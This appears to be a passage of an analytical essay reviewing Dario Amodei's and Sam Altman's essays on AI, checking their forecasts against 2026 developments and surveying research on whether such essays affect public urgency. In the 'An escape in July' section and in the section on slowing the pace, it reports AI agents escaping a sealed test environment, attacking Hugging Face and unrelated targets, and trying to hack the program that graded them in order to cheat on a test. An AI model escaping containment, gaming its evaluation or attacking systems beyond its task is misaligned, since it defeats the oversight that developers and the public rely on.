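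Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* renewed the objection to racing. It argued that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is suicidally reckless, and only international cooperation can make AI safe. It also argued that Amodei had ignored the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look like aggression to another. Belfield had made a similar argument in 2024. Amodei gave both critics more to object to by proposing that democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from within. He describes himself as a skeptic about cooperation, but he supports an international taboo on the worst uses of AI and thinks a global agreement on biological weapons might be possible.

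The gloomier tone of this essay didn't change the minds of people who had seen the 2024 essays as hype. Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human*, wrote in Futurism that AI leaders have a lot to gain from frightening their investors. Quartz described Amodei as warning the world from "a podium built out of venture capital".

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, made a more careful version of this argument. He thought the essay was as much marketing as a call to action, but didn't accuse Amodei of insincerity. He pointed out that Anthropic's safety work also makes its models more reliable, which businesses will pay for, and that Amodei repeatedly mentioned the constitution that sets Claude apart from competing products. Kahn found the remedies, especially the taxes and the founders' promise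 to give away 80 percent of their wealth, more newsworthy than the warnings.

He also reported that Amodei had predicted human-level AI within two years, but Amodei had written that there was a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a very strong chance in the next few.

### Which criticisms survive

The complaint that Amodei leaves out misalignment no longer holds for his writing as a whole. Pace had searched Anthropic's website and found no use of "extinction" or "disempower". In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei uses "extinction" only about animals, but he writes three times of AI exterminating humanity and discusses how it might disempower people. Mowshowitz is right that "autonomy risks" is a mild heading for these dangers, but the section's subject is clear. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Amodei answered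 the opposite charge, that he was too gloomy, by saying that his essays present the risks and the benefits equally. That is a fair description of the essays, judging by their length and detail.

The timing is harder to defend. Amodei raised misalignment in the Paris statement four months after "Machines of Loving Grace," and in "The Urgency of Interpretability" about six months after it, but he didn't publish a full account of the dangers for fifteen months. His "battle plan" therefore came out in 2026, the earliest year he had given in 2024 for the arrival of powerful AI. The later essay also doesn't help people who read only the first one, and he still hasn't said how likely the future in "Machines of Loving Grace" is.

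Amodei's writing on risks does not answer the charge that he builds what he warns about. Gizmodo raised the point in *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be ‘Mature’ Enough for Advanced AI*: "His company will continue to develop AI, by the way." In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune (2026).

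Amodei argues in Anthropic's defense that others would build powerful AI almost as quickly without it. Even if that's true, he also needs to show that Anthropic's presence makes things safer. He can cite the filters the company pays for, the alarming test results it publishes and the laws it helped to pass. His critics can respond that another leading company increases competition, which Amodei himself says makes it harder for everyone to concentrate on safety. He doesn't weigh these benefits against the added competition, or say what test result would make Anthropic stop training a stronger model.

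## 2026: how the forecasts held up and what the leaders now ask for

By December 2026, several of the essays' dates could be checked. Amodei had written in October 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". Anthropic was more definite in March 2025, when it told the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The first six rows of the table cover the parts of Amodei's definition of powerful AI one by one.

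| Forecast | Situation in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but the evidence from other fields is weaker | Met in mathematics |
| Uses whatever a remote worker can use | Agents write and run software and direct experiments on computers | Mostly met |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more | Days, not reliably weeks |
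| Operates robots and laboratory equipment | Agents run whole experiments on computers, but people still do most physical laboratory work | Partly met |
| Runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | More than a billion people use AI | Probably met |
| Copies collaborate | Teams of agents have proved theorems, and one group carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for | Met |
| Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | In June 2026, Amodei thought it was likely in another year or two | Probably too early |
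| Altman: agents do real cognitive work in 2025 | Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's code in early 2025 and over 80 percent by May 2026 | Right |
| Altman: systems "likely" find novel insights in 2026 | An OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems | Right |
| Altman: robots "may" do real-world tasks in 2027 | The year hasn't begun | Not due |
| Altman: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | 803 days had passed by 5 December | Not due |
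| Amodei: most diseases preventable or curable 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | A drug found with generative AI entered a late-stage trial in September | Not due |

Altman's forecasts held up partly because he worded them loosely. Mowshowitz called them bold in 2025, but only after allowing for the word "may" in them. Factory robots had been doing tasks in the real world for decades, so Altman must have meant something more capable, but he didn't say what.

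### How close powerful AI is

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, sought since 1859, followed in November, also with the help of AI. Radar Digital reported that in early December a team of Google DeepMind's agents, guided by a mathematician, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory.

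Amodei's definition covers most fields, though, and choosing what to work on is part of being a great scientist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of this skill. Researchers at the company found 129 moments at which a colleague working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model's answer beat the human's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent the previous November. But at 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' answers won only about 20 percent of the time.

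The figures on working alone come mainly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. For Claude models, this rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic wrote that the figure was doubling roughly every four months, which would bring it to about 57 hours, or seven working days, by December. That projection extrapolates beyond METR's tests, which could barely measure tasks longer than 16 hours. A model that fails half the time is also not yet the smart employee Amodei described. A person usually supervises longer projects. For example, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude for 11 days while it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language.

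The number of copies is easier to estimate. If a billion users each kept a model busy for five minutes a day, about 3.5 million copies would be running at any moment. But these would be copies of several companies' models, many of them weaker. Amodei had expected data centers to be large enough to run millions of copies of a single model by about 2027.

Amodei's forecast for powerful AI as a whole has slipped a little. In January 2026, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if the trends of the past decade continued for "only a year or two longer". The early end of his range had therefore moved from 2026 to the middle of 2027 in the twenty months since "Machines of Loving Grace". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus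 or minus a year or two", which is a wide margin for a forecast that looks only one or two years ahead. Still, if his 2024 statement that such a system might exist in 2026 turns out to be wrong by a year or two, he will have done much better than most experts of the time.

Progress has also sped up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Greenblatt complained in 2024 that the AI in Amodei's essay seems to stop getting smarter once it arrives. So far, AI has improved faster as it approaches the level the essay describes.

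### The hype objection and the complacency charge

As late as April 2026, Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* described many of Altman's statements as closer to "hustles" or "pitches" than to serious thinking. Its main example was "The Gentle Singularity", which nearly 600,000 people had read. That criticism is hard to maintain for his claims about AI's abilities after the autumn's mathematical results. A large majority of researchers in the professional association's survey that AI Now cited doubted that scaling up would produce AGI. They haven't been proven wrong, since powerful AI isn't here yet, but their position is now much harder to defend.

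The hype objection holds up better against the predicted benefits. On 9 September, the first patient in a late-stage trial received rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). In 2024, Amodei expected trials of very effective drugs to take about a year. His estimate applies only after powerful AI arrives, and rentosertib came from much weaker systems, so its timeline doesn't refute him. But Amodei warned in June that the usual regulatory process still takes seven to eight years, and that AI will "jam or overload" the system unless agencies change their rules, for example by accepting computer predictions in place of some animal tests.

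He hasn't pushed back his forecast for the cures. In September, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", or between 2031 and 2036, the same period he had called an aggressive timeline two years before. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2027 or 2028, his original method gives 2032 to 2038.

Some of the dangers in Amodei's later essays are likely to arrive years before the benefits in his first one. New drugs have to go through trials, but someone can use a model that finds software flaws to launch a cyberattack on the day it comes out. Amodei worries about this too, writing that nobody should want "the benefits of AI to be slowed while its risks loom large".

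The same accuracy makes the complacency charge more serious. The chance of a disaster within a given period is the chance that powerful AI arrives in that period multiplied by the chance that it then goes wrong. If arrival becomes more likely and the second chance stays the same, the risk rises. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader in 2024 saw a 20 percent chance of powerful AI by 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it would then go wrong. That gave a 2 percent chance of disaster by 2030. If the reader now thinks arrival by 2030 is 80 percent likely, the chance of disaster is 8 percent, without any change of mind about alignment. By the new estimate, the danger that an essay left out in 2024 was four times as large as the reader then believed.

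Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, accused Altman of both hyping AGI and playing down its arrival. The charge of hype has held up poorly, since the novel insights came on time. The charge of playing down AGI's arrival has held up well. Altman argued in "The Gentle Singularity" that people should solve alignment before spreading superintelligence widely, but the robust guarantee of alignment did not come on time.

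### An escape in July

In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of the company's sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Altman said on a podcast that month, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and expected what was coming to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He may have recorded the interview before the attack, so his remarks may not be a response to it.

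Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, doubted that the incident proved anything about a singularity. He said the models were still trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Both facts are reassuring about the July incident, but loss of control doesn't require an AI to invent its own goals. In 2015, Altman had worried about programs that reach the goals people give them in ways nobody predicted, as these agents did.

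### What the companies proposed before the escape

OpenAI had published its main policy document, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", in April. The 13-page paper's ideas include public wealth funds, a shorter working week, audits of AI systems and incident reporting. Altman compared the program to the New Deal. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought changes this large wouldn't happen without a serious political effort, which he didn't see. He called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", according to Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

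Others were kinder to the document. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thought it was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits. Soribel Feliz, who advised the Senate on AI in 2023 and 2024, had heard nearly all of its ideas in Senate meetings and said the mechanisms to carry them out were missing.

Calvin had firmer evidence than Leicht, who was guessing at a motive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. A company can sincerely favor safety rules in general and dislike a particular law, but Goldman quotes Calvin as saying that the attacks targeted politicians who were "pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

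In *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June, Anthropic proposed that governments and developers should be able to "slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work. It expected to do so itself if other leading developers did the same in a way everyone could verify. A pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic admits that checking would be very hard, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheats could take the lead. Earlier arms treaties took decades to build the necessary trust.

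This suggestion is closer to Tegmark's position than anything in "Machines of Loving Grace". He had wanted an agreement in 2024, and the weakest point of his plan was that neither side could be sure the other was keeping it. Anthropic promised research on that problem but did not promise to slow down alone, arguing that this would change who was in front without giving the world a way to deliberate. *AI and Its Discontents*, in Dispatches, called the suggestion radical by the industry's standards but "a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse". The Miami Herald observed that Anthropic's safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar".

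Six days later, Amodei asked for a binding law. He wanted independent experts to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an airplane. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposal as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. A year earlier, Altman had told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

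Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than what the essay proposed. Under the bill, which Politico obtained and published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage that overrode some state laws.

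The June essay also contains Amodei's most direct comment on optimism as a strategy. He rejected the view of some people in the industry that AI needed "better marketing", writing that people worry because the risks are real, "not because AI CEOs have been insufficiently Panglossian". This is compatible with his 2024 argument that fear wasn't enough and people needed hope, but his emphasis has shifted toward the risks.

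### "We must slow the pace"

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. He gave two reasons for going further. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

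His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with legal help from governments.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

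Amodei also explained why he hadn't wanted a pause in 2023. He wrote that the models of the time couldn't deceive or scheme well enough to be worth studying, and that using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk. His argument is reasonable for experiments but applies less to theory, law or inspections, which could have started earlier. Anthropic had just complained that the world doesn't have decades to build a system for verifying a pause.

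Amodei's change of mind also fits Stewart's objection to waiting for evidence. Amodei wrote in 2025 that only truly compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown possible, and in 2026 that evidence came from an escape that hurt nobody. The policy of waiting did not ensure that the first clear warning would be mild.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the leaders of the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview published that day, he said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

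Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver" from antitrust rules for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or for legislation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman is right about steps a company can take alone, such as letting evaluators in, but Amodei is right about agreements between rivals on how fast to improve their products, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

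Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. They sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, claiming that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

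The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but their lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies governed its safety. The pressure described in the July statement, however, keeps any one company from slowing down alone. The lawsuit therefore leaves government action as the remaining option, but President Trump had rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

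Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position appeals most to the one that is ahead, and Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". The commitment to admit evaluators is better evidence of good faith than the essay, because it gives outsiders a chance to discover whether the company is breaking its promises.

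### Releases after the call to slow down

By 26 September, Fortune was reporting that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a test environment and that the company was pausing training for the second time. Companies still kept releasing new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that this was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

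None of this strictly contradicts what the leaders had said. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training and that "progress will still seem fast", and the companies might have released even stronger models without pacing. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing how fast each company could have gone. METR came closest to finding out when it examined Anthropic in the autumn, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. The redaction is a sensible precaution in a race, but it means the public has to take much of the answer on trust.

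The American lead over China may also be too short for the delay Amodei wanted. He hoped for an extra year or two for alignment, while Anthropic had said the lead was "at least several months". Unless it is much longer than that, the companies can't get the whole delay from the second step of his plan without falling behind, and would need the third step, an agreement with China.

On 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, Amodei published five principles for AI legislation and warned that the technology industry should not regulate itself (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that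 the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right that it depends on them, but he could still estimate the danger if companies carry on as they are and the danger if they adopt his plan, just as a doctor can tell a smoker the chance of lung cancer with and without quitting.

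## Evidence on whether the essays changed anyone's sense of urgency

No published study appears to have given some people one of these essays and others a different text, so nobody knows whether the essays made readers more or less inclined to act. Closely related work is also scarce. *The As-If Machine* (2026), published in October, describes an AI writing tool that, in two experiments, made distant AI risks feel closer to its users, but it leaves positive futures to later studies.

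The nearest thing to a test is a single survey question. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters a passage from "The Gentle Singularity", without Altman's name, about the enormous gains AI would bring by speeding up science. Thirty-eight percent agreed with it and 18 percent disagreed. Agreement was lower for a quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI development a moral obligation (32 percent agreed and 31 percent disagreed), and much higher for one from Pope Leo XIV asking the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment (60 percent agreed).

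The Institute for Family Studies survey measured whether voters agreed with Altman's passage about the benefits of AI, not whether it changed their minds. The results suggest that people can like his account and still worry about AI: 71 percent of voters called AI concerning or a big threat, and about 80 percent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. The institute opposes federal limits on state AI laws, though it says it tried to word the questions neutrally.

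### Who read the essays

Ars Technica reported in April 2026 that "The Gentle Singularity" had nearly 600,000 readers. That is a large number for a blog post, but even if every reader were an American adult, they would make up little more than 0.2 percent of American adults. Many more people learned of the essay secondhand. Fortune (2026) was still describing it in July, thirteen months after Altman posted it.

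There seems to be no comparable published figure for "Machines of Loving Grace", but researchers could trace its reach through its most famous phrase, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which few people would come up with on their own. Amodei repeated the phrase in his Paris statement and in his January 2026 essay, but nobody seems to have counted how often officials or legislators use it. A count would show only that the idea had reached them, because a senator could use the phrase to argue for safety tests, export controls or more data centers.

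### Experiments with other texts about AI

Several researchers have tested how hopeful or alarming texts about AI, other than these essays, affect people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, had people read a made-up politician's statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, used good and bad news about AI's effect on the environment. Johanna compared fearful, hopeful and mixed articles about AI catastrophe for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people headlines about extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits.

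Three smaller studies included warnings. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, but also gave a separate group articles about AI's dangers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave AI experts one of three warnings or a neutral article.

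The last column of the table grades each study by how much it can reveal about the abundance essays, not by its general quality.

| Study | Design and sample | Effect | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Randomized; 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy | Share wanting politicians to intervene: optimistic −2.6 points, balanced +4.0, pessimistic +6.7 | Fair. Tests optimism, but mostly about jobs |
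| Brodeur and colleagues | Randomized; 2,142 Americans | Support for regulating AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100: good news −4.2 (not significant), bad news +5.4 | Fair to weak. Narrow subject |
| Johanna | Randomized; 1,200 Americans | All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator; the fearful one raised the share calling extinction risk "extremely high" from 2 to 9 percent | Weak. The hopeful article also described the danger |
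| Hoes and Gilardi | Three randomized experiments; 10,800 people in the US and UK | Extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | Weak. The analysis is about warnings |
| Hou and colleagues | Before and after; 97 readers of the warnings | Gloomier about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing; inconclusive on loss of control | Weak. No hopeful text |
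| Kestin and Soares | Before and after; 89 people who chose to attend | Average estimate of the risk of extinction or similar rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent | Very weak. No comparison group |
| Field | Randomized; 111 experts, of whom 87 continued past the reading | No significant change | Very weak. About 22 people per text |

The optimistic statement in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues is the closest of these texts to an abundance essay. It promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. Among people who saw no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The optimistic statement lowered this by 2.6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true fall was probably between 0.2 and 5 points, so the effect may have been close to zero.

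The balanced statement is more relevant to the dispute over what Altman left out. It combined the promises with the dangers and raised demand for intervention by 4 points. The 6.6-point gap between the two versions is a rough estimate of the effect of leaving out the dangers. But those dangers were lost jobs and worse working conditions, which people understand without explanation. A passage on misalignment might have less effect. The balanced version also promised different policies, so the warnings may not account for the whole gap.

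The statements affected people's willingness to act differently from their support for intervention. The optimistic statement made people 3 points less willing to sign a petition on the subject, which fits the charge of complacency, but the balanced statement lowered willingness by 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Reading that the future is uncertain may discourage people from acting at least as much as reading that it will be good.

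About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people and found no remaining differences. But the survey could easily have missed a 2.6-point effect that had lasted in full, because with about 750 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of around 7 points or more. A presidential election in between also makes the result harder to interpret.

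In both of the larger experiments that compared good news with bad, the bad news had the larger effect. Brodeur and colleagues found that good news made people much more optimistic about AI and the environment, by about 20 points on their scale, but barely changed their support for regulation and didn't make them more hopeful about AI's effect on humanity. Bad news did affect that broader outlook, lowering hope about AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points. If the abundance essays work similarly, the main harm may come less from the essays calming readers than from Altman and Amodei not raising the alarm they could have.

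Johanna's experiment gives some support to Amodei's belief that fear isn't enough. People who had read the hopeful article were the most supportive of regulation, though the difference from those who had read the fearful one could be chance. Readers of the hopeful article also found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. But the fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Johanna urged caution in interpreting the results because she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

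Her hopeful article also differed from "Machines of Loving Grace". It explained that AI could escape human control and then described promising efforts to prevent this, whereas Amodei's essay is hopeful about benefits such as curing cancer. People who hope a danger can be reduced have a reason to work on reducing it, but hope for AI's benefits may not give them one.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the claim, common among critics of hype, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They found no consistent evidence for it. One group in their study read only about AI's benefits, and one of the experiments also measured support for AI governance. Their article doesn't report whether reading about the benefits made that group less worried about the risks, but they have published the data, so someone could check without recruiting new participants.

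Warnings about extinction may also be less persuasive than other warnings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. One explanation it considers is that reminders of death make people defensive. After Soares, who had commented on Altman's draft in 2023, gave the talk at Harvard, people who knew little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates of the risk. Nine of the 15 in that group did, compared with none of the ten self-described experts. Some of the audience may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

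### Hope in other fields

Psychologists have studied more generally whether imagining a good future makes people work for it. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer (2002) followed graduates looking for work. Those with the most positive daydreams about it sent out fewer applications and had fewer job offers two years later, while those who merely thought success was likely did better. In later experiments, Heather Kappes and Oettingen found that fantasizing about an ideal future left people with less energy.

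A fantasy lets people enjoy success in advance, while an expectation is a judgment that effort will pay off. "Machines of Loving Grace" contains some of both. Amodei didn't give odds, which would have made it more clearly an expectation.

The best evidence from outside AI for the complacency charge is probably Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding's *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), a study in which Americans read about global carbon emissions. An optimistic message about progress made people feel less at risk and less distressed than a pessimistic one, and so it did less to motivate them to reduce emissions. But the optimistic message reported that the problem itself was shrinking, and neither Altman nor Amodei wrote that misalignment was shrinking.

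In contrast, *Functions of Utopia* (2018), by Julian Fernando and colleagues, found that people who thought about an ideal society became more willing to criticize their own society and to work to change it. The effect seemed to depend on comparing the ideal with the present. Oettingen had similarly found that people try harder at personal goals if they picture the good outcome and then the obstacle, provided they think they can succeed. By that account, an essay about abundance should motivate readers if it plainly describes the obstacles to achieving it. Amodei's opening sentences describe them in general terms. "The Intelligence Age" is specific about chips and electricity, which may well have motivated some readers to build data centers.

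### What the polls can't show

Polls give little sign that the American public has become complacent. The Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 51 percent in August 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025. Altman's first essay and Amodei's came out between the last two surveys. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, most adults thought AI was developing too fast. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found more concern than excitement in every group it examined. Toscano and Stone describe concern as "growing rapidly", but a single survey can't show growth, and Pew's figures were flat through at least mid-2025.

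The essays may still have made people complacent, because concern might have risen further without them. During the same two years, people also used new models, read about lost jobs, heard warnings from some of the same company leaders and voted in a presidential election, any of which could have affected their concern. Pollsters mostly ask about AI in general, so the answers may reflect worry about jobs more than worry about losing control of AI.

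In any case, the effect would be too small for a poll to pick up. Suppose all 600,000 readers of "The Gentle Singularity" were American adults, and it lowered their support for regulation by 2.6 points, as the optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention in the experiment. That would be

600,000 × 0.026 = 15,600 people,

or about six in every 100,000 adults. The AI Policy Institute's poll had a margin of error of 4.2 points, or 4,200 in every 100,000.

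Readers' worries may also have prompted the essays. If Pethokoukis was right that Altman wrote "The Gentle Singularity" partly in response to a gloomy Pew survey, then worry found among readers in the month the soothing essay appeared would be a reason he wrote it rather than a result of it.

### The policy turn of 2025

Governments did become less concerned with safety, at least in what they said. Britain called its November 2023 meeting of governments and companies the AI Safety Summit, while France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the US vice president, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. President Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test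 results with the government.

Governments had reasons other than the essays to become more welcoming to AI, although two of the essays had come out a few months earlier. The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI in its July 2024 platform, two months before "The Intelligence Age" came out, and the election put that promise into effect. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 then made many governments more afraid of falling behind, and the money going into data centers gave them another reason to welcome AI. Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, so at least one of the essayists was opposing the shift as it happened.

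Battiston and colleagues suggest another reason politicians did little. Voters want action on AI, but politicians who talk about it don't mobilize them, and most people prefer a balanced position that is hard for either side to campaign on. So a politician could be quite worried about AI and still campaign on something else.

The policy turn also wasn't uniform, although legislators and the White House could all read the same essays. California and New York passed their transparency laws after the essays appeared. According to Toscano and Stone, Republican leaders in Congress twice failed to attach a ban on state AI laws to must-pass bills, and Trump then signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework instead.

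### A test of the essays

An experiment could show how the essays affect ordinary readers. Researchers would randomly assign people to read an abundance essay, the same essay with an added section on misalignment, or a neutral explanation of how AI works. They would then ask everyone the same questions about whether and how soon the government should act.

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. Suppose half of the people who read the neutral text support stricter regulation, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3 points. Each group then needs

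n = 2 × 7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.03² ≈ 4,360 people.

The 7.85 combines the 80 percent chance of detection with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The three groups total about 13,080 people, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues recruited. If the researchers correct for making three comparisons, each group needs about 5,800 people.

An experiment with 13,080 people would be affordable. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, and at that rate the payments would total about $216,000, before the recruiting company's fees. Participants could read "The Gentle Singularity" in a session of that length, but probably not "Machines of Loving Grace." If many people gave up halfway through the longer essay, those who finished would no longer be comparable with the other groups. The researchers could use an excerpt, but critics and defenders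 would argue over which one.

The researchers should leave the author's name on the essay, because real readers knew who had written it. Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a message came from a scientist or a journalist, but neither source was selling AI products. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Dror Walter and colleagues found in a June 2025 article in PNAS Nexus that Americans see AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general. Readers may trust the head of an AI company even less.

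If people who read the plain essay wanted less action than those who read the neutral text, the complacency charge would have its first direct support. If the two groups gave the same answers but the section on misalignment raised support for action, the essay would have missed a chance to warn people but not made them complacent. If the plain essay raised support, it might have inspired people, as Amodei would expect, or alarmed them. Asking readers when they expect superintelligence and how they feel about it would help distinguish these explanations.

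With 4,360 people per group, finding no difference would rule out effects larger than about 2 points in either direction. The researchers should also repeat the questions two months later and offer a real petition to sign, since the earlier experiment showed how easily people's actions can differ from their opinions.

### Engineers, investors and officials

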